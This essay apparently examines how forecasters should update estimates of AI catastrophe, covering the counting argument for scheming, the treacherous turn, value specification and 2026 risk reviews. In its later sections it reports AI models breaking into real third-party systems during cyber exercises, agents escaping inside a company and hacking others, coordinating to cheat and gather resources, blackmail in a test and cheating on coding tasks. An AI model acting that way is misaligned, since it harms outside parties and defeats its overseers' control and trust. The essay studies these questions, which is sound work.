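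Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, supports this view with examples of failed space missions. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that they could fix unforeseen problems. In 1982, an update intended to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. The Mars Observer probe was lost after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded. NASA understood the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested its equipment, but that was not enough.

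These surprises interfered with a plan for success. A threat argument instead describes an obstacle, and when it turns out to be mistaken, the obstacle may be smaller or absent. Critics of the rocket comparison have pointed out that someone listing the problems of returning a spacecraft to Earth could easily foresee the heat of re-entry but fail to foresee heat-resistant tiles, and so be too pessimistic. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has also noted that outside observers often overestimate how hard a technical problem is.

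Conservation of expected evidence also implies that if refuting A would raise the risk estimate by showing how little people understand, then confirming A would have to lower it, which few pessimists would accept.

The analogy also assumes much of what it is supposed to show. *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* objects that getting a rocket right the first time might add only 10% to its cost, while Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the added cost of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) to be something more like 1,000%. Commenters on his 2026 post added that having only one attempt does not make failure likely. Both sides in a war may have only one attempt, and one of them usually wins. An AI that tried to seize power might also have only one attempt.

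The engineering argument is therefore much stronger when a safety method fails than when a threat argument does. A safety method is part of someone's plan, as the Viking lander's update system was, so an unexpected flaw in it is a reason to worry more about the rest of the plan.

### Present systems say little about future ones

A more modest defence is that good behaviour by present AI systems is weak evidence about systems that could overpower people. Yudkowsky compares relying on it to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars. The test is weak because a would-be thief can behave well with the small sum and steal the large one. Developers face a similar problem because they can safely experiment only on systems that would not kill everyone if the experiment failed.

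Even weak evidence should count for something, and the dispute is about how weak it is. The safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people will be able to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher in the field, observed that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. In the discussion of the 2026 post, Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never claimed people would learn nothing, only that they would not learn enough. One commenter answered that the disagreement is then about quantities, which the post's historical analogies cannot supply.

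A forecaster can make the numbers explicit. Suppose a test of present systems has a 90% chance of a clean result if AI will turn out to be safe and an 80% chance if a catastrophe is coming. A clean result lowers a 20% estimate of catastrophe only to 18.2%, whereas misbehaviour doubles the odds of catastrophe and raises the estimate to 33.3%. Under these assumptions, it is coherent to update little on clean results and much more on misbehaviour. But the same assumptions imply that only 12% of such tests will show misbehaviour. If half of them do, the forecaster misjudged how often such systems misbehave and should revise both likelihoods before doubling the odds again.

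The defence of unequal updating should also get weaker as AI improves. Clean results from a simple chatbot are weak evidence about how a system that can run a company would behave, but they are stronger evidence when they come from a system that can almost run one. A forecaster who discounts both equally needs to explain what changes between the system that can almost run a company and the one that can.

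### Worry that survives where analysis is hard

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have records of past temperature changes and models that have proven somewhat accurate. People studying misaligned AI have mostly had ambiguous concepts, loose analogies, observations of systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and a single example, the evolution of human intelligence.

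In Garfinkel's account, someone who first hears about a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If they could then study it thoroughly, their estimate might have about a 90% chance of falling to almost zero and a 10% chance of rising to almost 100%. Suppose they start with ten such risks, study nine, and find them all harmless. They can't analyze the tenth well enough to change their estimate, so it stays at 10%. That risk is now their greatest worry, although they have learned nothing alarming about it.

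Garfinkel considers this attitude completely coherent, though an outsider might see it as a preference for vague fears. A person can believe that clearer thinking would probably show that AI is no great danger, yet be unable to rule out that it would show the opposite. They may reasonably work on AI even if their efforts will "probably look a bit misguided after the fact".

This answers the charge of biased updating, but the starting estimate is still open to challenge. Garfinkel notes that some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if they started near 50% and needed evidence to go lower. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and need to be persuaded to go higher. Past scares could provide a rough test. For example, if 10% were the right estimate for each of 30 past risks, there would be only about a 4% chance of all 30 proving harmless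 after thorough study.

On this account, a good refutation makes the subject slightly clearer, so a forecaster cannot ignore it because the subject is difficult. Someone who says that AI risk is too hard to analyse, but raises their estimate whenever a new analysis is alarming, is using that excuse only against reassuring analyses.

### Which arguments people find and pass on

Even a forecaster who updates correctly on every argument they hear can go wrong if those arguments are a biased selection. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gave this as one reason for his unease about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He suspected selection effects in both which arguments people discover and which ones they spread, and noted that no community had put as much effort into looking for arguments against the danger. He also cited social pressure among people who work on AI risk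 and the uncertainty that builds up in long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts, though he still considered the risk important.

Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 5% hears five arguments for danger and treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. This multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the estimate to 63%. But perhaps dozens of people were looking for such arguments and hardly anyone was looking for the opposite. If they had a 90% chance of finding five persuasive ones in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, then finding five has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the estimate should rise to 7.3%. Any further change would have to come from examining the arguments themselves.

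A commenter who thinks the danger is extremely high replied that an imbalance of effort matters much less once a field has matured, because people have found most of the arguments and readers can judge them directly without wondering what else a search would have found. The same commenter thought that social pressure outside the field is stronger and pushes the other way, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Another commenter, whose own estimate was around 5%, said that people just outside the field already discount what its most worried members say.

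These replies weaken the charge but don't remove it. Fields can be more or less mature, and Sempere's concern applies most to a forecaster who has heard the arguments only from people who find them convincing. Critics' arguments can be filtered too, since companies that build AI have a reason to fund and repeat reassuring ones. In either case, the remedy is for the forecaster to estimate how many arguments of each kind they would have heard if the opposite conclusion were true.

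### Is the case for catastrophe unfalsifiable?

The most sweeping charge is that no evidence could lower a pessimist's estimate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin the essay by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. They would have a reason to reject the book's conclusion even if it were true, so their rejection is weak evidence, but their arguments still need an answer.

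Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that sufficiently powerful systems will then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory which makes predictions about superintelligent AI but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they do not ask for an existing superintelligence as proof. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare saying that the systems may only be acting friendly to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models that would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible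 with such models all along.

One response is that arguments do not have to be empirical to count. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay pointed out that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so the theory predicts its absence today. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar point with a parable about a fraudulent investment company. The company's spokesperson boasts of its record of repaying investors, then calls a sceptic's warning unfalsifiable because the sceptic cannot say for certain that the company will collapse within two years. The parable shows that a good record can precede disaster. It helps less in deciding whether AI resembles the company, because people have seen many such frauds collapse but have never observed a superintelligence.

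A more general reply is that a theory can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. Suppose pessimists and optimists both give a 90% chance to well-behaved chatbots in the 2020s and disagree only about what much more powerful AI will do. The chatbots' good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't favour either theory over the other. But the pessimists did make a risky prediction relative to someone who thought powerful AI would never arrive, and AI progress has been evidence in their favour.

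The reply works only if the pessimists actually expected what happened. If they had no firm view and gave friendly chatbots a 50% chance, while optimists gave them 90%, the likelihood ratio is 5/9 and a 20% estimate should fall to 12.2%. A theory vague enough to allow any outcome is hard to refute outright, but it becomes less probable whenever a more specific rival turns out to be right. This is the best reading of the complaint about failed anticipation, and it supports a moderate reduction in the estimate rather than rejection of the whole case.

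Conservation of expected evidence also limits what the pessimists can claim. Barnett and colleagues report that Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as support for their theory, including blackmail by one model in a test and regular cheating on coding tasks by another. If such behaviour raises the theory's probability, its absence would have lowered it. The theory is therefore testable, and good behaviour is evidence against it, though it may not be strong evidence. Developers train their systems to be friendly, so friendliness is probable whatever the systems' underlying preferences, whereas blackmail despite that training is more informative. Barnett and colleagues dispute even this, arguing that every item on the list is recognisably human and so fits a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives.

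Pessimists sometimes argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Critics answer that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky next month, so the forecast can be checked before the impact. The chess prediction is also safe because such programs have already won many games. Neither side has a comparable record for superintelligence. A claim that nobody can yet test may be true, but near-certainty about it has to come from theoretical arguments rather than new observations.

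*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, reaches a similar view. Its author suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people's starting assumptions. The response also discusses Ege Erdil's suspicion that people with many different arguments for one conclusion are engaged in motivated reasoning, a question on which Ngo and Dai disagreed. Erdil contrasts them with economists, who oppose tariffs for much the same few reasons. The response points out that economists have a vast amount of data on tariffs, and that sceptics about AI risk also disagree among themselves. Some expect alignment to be easy, while others expect it to be hard but think control will be manageable. The variety of arguments does not lead the author to lower the risk estimate much, but the author takes the disagreement as a reason not to be very confident of catastrophe.

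### Checks anyone can apply

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if forecasters wrote down likelihoods before the evidence arrived. Before critics publish an analysis of mechanism A, a forecaster can record how many percentage points A contributes to the risk estimate, how likely the critics are to refute it, and what the new estimate will be in each case. Any later claim that A never mattered can then be checked against this record. The figures will often be rough, but the forecaster can check that the new estimates, weighted by probability, average to the present one, and revise the figures if they don't.

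A forecaster who has already heard the news can still check the update by asking what would have raised the estimate, and by how much. Suppose the critics had an 80% chance of refuting A, and their success lowered the estimate from 20% to 19%. Their failure should then have raised it to 24%. If the forecaster would have raised it to 40%, the refutation should have lowered it to 15%. Someone who cannot name any result that would have raised the estimate has no grounds for lowering it, and should treat the episode as uninformative. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say, in effect, that they would accept evidence from experiments as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This check exposes that habit, because if one result of an experiment would raise the estimate, another must lower it.

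The same updating rule should apply when safety arguments fail as when threat arguments fail. Undercutting a threat argument that had doubled the odds of catastrophe should halve them, and undercutting a safety argument that had halved the odds should double them. From 20%, the first update leads to 11.1% and the second to 33.3%. It is better to compare these updates in odds, because in percentage points they are 8.9 and 13.3, which wrongly suggests a bias towards alarm. A pessimist who stays at 20% after a threat argument fails, because other threats remain, should be equally unmoved when a safety technique fails and other techniques remain. An optimist at 2% who drops to 1% whenever a threat argument fails should be willing to rise to about 4% when an equally strong safety argument fails.

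## Retired and disputed arguments in the AI debate

The forecaster's mechanism A was proved impossible, but arguments about AI are seldom settled so clearly. Proponents drop a premise without saying so, or deny that they ever relied on it, and an argument that seemed finished can return when the technology changes.

### The sudden jump in capability

In 2019 the researcher Tom Adamczewski examined how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the book's argument depends on assuming that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in the abilities of a single system rather than through gradual progress. A jump could give that system a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. A jump would also leave developers no chance to solve alignment by trial and error, and would allow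 a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail.

By 2019, several prominent arguments no longer assumed that AI progress would be sudden. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still saw misalignment as the danger, but argued that even gradual progress would eventually push human values aside if people deployed misaligned systems throughout the economy. Other writers worried about deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

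Nobody had refuted the sudden-jump argument. Of the five kinds of retirement, its decline was closest to the kind in which people stop making an argument, and some of the change may have come from new people joining the field. One commenter on Adamczewski's analysis said that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main risk, and that by 2019 more of them were "inside the fence".

The right update depends on how likely a forecaster had thought the jump was. A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if there is a jump and 10% if progress is gradual. With even odds on a jump, the overall estimate is 20%. If the forecaster then finds good reasons to expect gradual progress and lowers the chance of a jump to 10%, the estimate falls to 12%. Staying at 20% would mean raising the risk under gradual progress from 10% to nearly 19%, and the arguments of Christiano and Grace would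 have to justify that increase. Another commenter thought that many people motivated by the jump had considered it less than 50% likely but worth preparing for. With the same risks, lowering the chance of a jump from 15% to 10% would reduce the estimate only from 13% to 12%.

The assumption looks less dated in 2026. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, revisited Good's paper in November because AI is now automating part of AI research. In an assessment published that month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between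 March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

Forecasters who expected a fast takeoff have also been checking their predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff, or for AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Lifland and Kokotajlo's team has since shortened its timelines dramatically. Christiano, once a leading advocate of the view that takeoff would be gradual, now expects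 very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

These forecasts revive only part of Bostrom's argument, because progress can be very fast without a jump. Fast progress makes a decisive lead easier to get. A six-month lead over the nearest rival makes a developer's models 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability by some measure doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every two months. Fast progress also leaves less time for trial and error. The treacherous turn has regained the least support. Developers and testers caught AI systems taking unauthorised actions during 2026, which fits the prediction that weaker systems would misbehave visibly first.

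In the example, the forecaster had assumed that gradual progress would be slow when putting its risk at 10%. The forecaster can now give a 10% chance to a jump, 40% to fast but continuous progress, and 50% to slow progress, with risks of 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. The new estimate is 16%, which is higher than 12% but below the original 20%. Someone who has kept the separate figures can make this revision easily. A forecaster who set the chance of a jump to zero in 2019 cannot raise it by conditionalising on any evidence.

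Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the recent updates but thinks many of them came late. He asks what people had expected to read in a METR report from inside Anthropic. This is a fair application of conservation of expected evidence, since only the surprising part of a report should change anyone's estimate. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%, and warns that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

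### The difficulty of specifying human values

A dispute from 2023 concerns an argument that its supposed proponents deny making. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023), who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic.

Barnett distinguished three things an AI might do with human values. It might understand them privately, which is of limited use because it could lie about them or stay silent. It might provide a function that tells people how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Or it might care about the values and act on them. Barnett said MIRI's writers had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, but had expected the other two to be hard. GPT-4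 answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant, so it seemed well on the way to providing such a function.

The evidence about what MIRI had claimed came from its older writings. In Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares discussed Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task".

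Soares replied that he did not particularly recall anyone arguing that AI would fail to work out what people value. As he remembered it, "the hard bit is in making it care". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that people could not infer from AI's skill with language that alignment is easy, unless MIRI had once considered poor language skills a big part of why alignment looked hard. He could find no sign that it had, and MIRI's first technical agenda had explicitly said otherwise. Bensinger did update on a different point, because he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it matched people at science.

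The size of the update depends on which account of the past is right. Two people could both have given an 80% chance that alignment would fail. One might have thought there was a 60% chance that nobody would solve the specification problem in time and an independent 50% chance that nobody would make AI care, while the other thought nearly all the difficulty was in making AI care.

| What the person expected | Specification fails | Caring fails | Alignment fails, before | Alignment fails, once specification is solved |
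|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are hard | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Only caring is hard | 2% | 79.6% | 80% | 79.6% |

The same news changes the first person's estimate by 30 percentage points and the second person's by less than half a point, and neither is reasoning badly. But the second person's small update is justified only if they held their low figure for specification before the news, and memory is unreliable evidence of that. One participant recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. That was before GPT-4 but after GPT-3, so it does not show what anyone believed in 2007. Barnett cited older evidence from 2010, when Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This suggests that Yudkowsky expected good language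 understanding to arrive too late to help with alignment.

Barnett's reading of the older texts fits the written record, at least as a description of what many readers took from them. A reviewer on LessWrong said the whole community, not only MIRI, had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and complained that most early replies to Barnett attacked claims he had not made. Another thought anyone reading the old essays fresh could judge their content better than people relying on memories more than ten years old. A year later, Barnett stood by the post but regretted its careless wording, which had led readers to think he was accusing MIRI of expecting AI not to understand people.

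This is the kind of retirement in which an observation shows a premise to be false, though here it does so only partly. GPT-4 gives good answers to ordinary questions, but a powerful system searching for the highest-scoring outcome might find strange cases where the function is wrong, a difficulty that MIRI's writers called edge instantiation. Someone in the first row of the table could therefore leave a 10% chance that specification fails, which puts the estimate at 55%. That is still a large fall for anyone who had expected both parts to be hard.

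### The counting argument for scheming

An AI that schemes pretends to share its developers' interests while it plans to escape or gain power. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a "counting argument" for expecting this. In this argument, an AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training without scheming, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will do well in training to get the chance to pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

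In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning with a parody based on a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a vast number of functions give the right answer on all 992 examples. Only a tiny share of those functions are right on even half of the other pairs. By the same counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add.

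Researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and some of these networks lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope concluded that it is a mistake to treat every outcome as equally likely just because nobody knows which ones training favours. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

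Carlsmith replied that he had never put most weight on the strict version of the argument. He preferred a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until somebody shows that training avoids it. In his analogy, a man named Bob eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, Chinese is a good guess for what he ate. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that guess much. Carlsmith added that his report contains two arguments for scheming that are not just restatements of the counting argument, and that if all of them turned out to be bogus, this would be an important update to his overall estimate of catastrophe.

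Other critics said that the parody should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes defended versions of this reply. Byrnes argued that a corrected count still favours schemers, because a powerful AI with nearly any goal would give the right answers in training. One LessWrong reader had grudgingly rated the essay +9 for its comparison with overfitting, but cut the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes.

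In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the attack to MIRI's position as a whole, including the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay compares that position to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution does find them, because it keeps what works and builds on it. But natural selection removes useless proteins, whereas training cannot remove schemers in this way if they earn as much reward as honest systems. Some other feature of the training process must determine which one results. The addition example seriously weakens the strict counting argument by showing that training can strongly favor some solutions over others with equal scores, but it does not show whether training favors schemers or honest systems.

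The attack on the counting argument for scheming is a disputed case of undercutting. If the counting argument had raised a forecaster's credence in scheming from 10% to 30%, fully accepting the attack should return it to 10%. Lowering it further to 0.1% would require separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 against scheming. Belrose and Pope offer two arguments that go part of the way. They say that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning a schemer needs. They also say that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees its chance. Byrnes replies that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes it can plan and deceive. AI agents can also now complete hours of software work, which makes the first argument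 less reassuring than it was in 2024.

Tests since then have found misbehaviour, but it is hard to tell whether any of it is scheming. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

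In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real third-party systems during exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

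A model that pursues its assigned task too aggressively would behave like this even without a hidden goal. A careful schemer would be more likely to behave well in a test. If such incidents are three times as probable when training tends to produce schemers as when it does not, a 10% credence in that tendency should rise to 25%, and a 0.1% credence to 0.3%. The large search is reassuring about the number of break-ins, but those transcripts would show no sign of a schemer waiting for its chance. The incidents count more clearly against Belrose and Pope's broader claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want.

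### A reassurance that may expire

Arguments for safety can also be retired, sometimes without being refuted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models, if misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. In its case for safety, the company judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind was very unlikely, and that safeguards were at least somewhat likely to limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

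In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but for different reasons. They thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

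It matters which factor keeps a risk estimate low, because capabilities are the one factor developers are trying to change. In both of the invented assessments in the table, multiplying three probabilities gives a 0.5% risk from current models.

| Main reason for the low figure | Capable of causing a catastrophe | Dangerously misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are capable |
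|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capabilities | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Good evidence of alignment | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the first row, the risk grows twentyfold even though no one has learned anything bad about alignment. The headline "evaluators agree that the risk is low" would be accurate for both rows, but a reader who remembers only the headline will not know when to stop relying on it.

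A forecaster who expects the argument to expire should already have allowed for that. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developers will build sufficiently capable models within a few years, and a 10% chance that such models would cause a catastrophe, as in the first row. The risk over those years is then 9% today, and it should rise only to 10% when the models arrive. Only the estimate for *current* models will jump from 0.5% to 10%. Someone whose long-run estimate also jumps by that much had been treating a temporary reason as a permanent one. The optimist at 2% who counts on weak models therefore has less support for that estimate than it seems, and a pessimist who raises a long-run estimate when models become capable on schedule makes the opposite mistake.

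The pace of AI progress may be changing. In November, with much more access to internal information, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, a safety margin that would have lasted two years lasts one. Anthropic also says, in listing its report's limitations, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Bostrom's sudden jump, which for years few people used as their main reason to worry, is therefore now a reason to doubt assurances that the risk is low.

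Losing this reassurance does not add evidence of misalignment. If models become capable and the 20% in the first row still rests on the same weak evidence, the risk is 10%, and new tests could raise or lower it. A forecaster who raises the estimate to 50% because "the last defence has gone" commits the bad reasons fallacy.

### How participants describe their own updates

On 16 September 2026, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They describe AI agents that automate hours of programming and a model with the hacking ability of a nation state. They also describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. In their account, groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire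 resources.

Those events concern what AI systems do, not just what they understand, so they bear on the part of the problem that Soares had called hard. He can therefore consistently give them more weight than GPT-4's sensible answers about ethics. By the same standard, obedient behaviour also counts, and it was a large part of Barnett's evidence. The charge that the book's case is unfalsifiable would be easier to settle with a record from September 2025 of how likely the authors thought such breakouts were.

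The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, divides a debate into layers, starting with the arguments that come to mind first, then the common replies to them, then the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own arguments against extinction risk were basically from the first layer. When he talked to Yudkowsky for three hours in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now says that anyone who dismisses the risk for first-layer reasons should know that those reasons have answers, and needs "answers to those answers".

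Gowers also admits that he put off reading about the subject because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he did not want, just as he had once avoided a book on animal welfare that supposedly turned its readers into vegetarians. When he finally read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. Such avoidance can keep a person's risk estimate low even if they respond sensibly to every argument they read.

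A standard answer, if it is good, undercuts the objection. If doubts about AI having wants had led a reader to halve their odds of extinction, leaving an estimate of 5%, a good answer should return that estimate to about 9.5%. A reader who knows that an answer exists but has not yet judged whether it works should raise the estimate by less, since the answer may have a rebuttal. Gowers has not settled on a figure. He joined the scientific advisory panel of an institute that Jacob Tsimerman founded to bring mathematicians into AI safety, and says he did so because he does not know how worried he ought to be.
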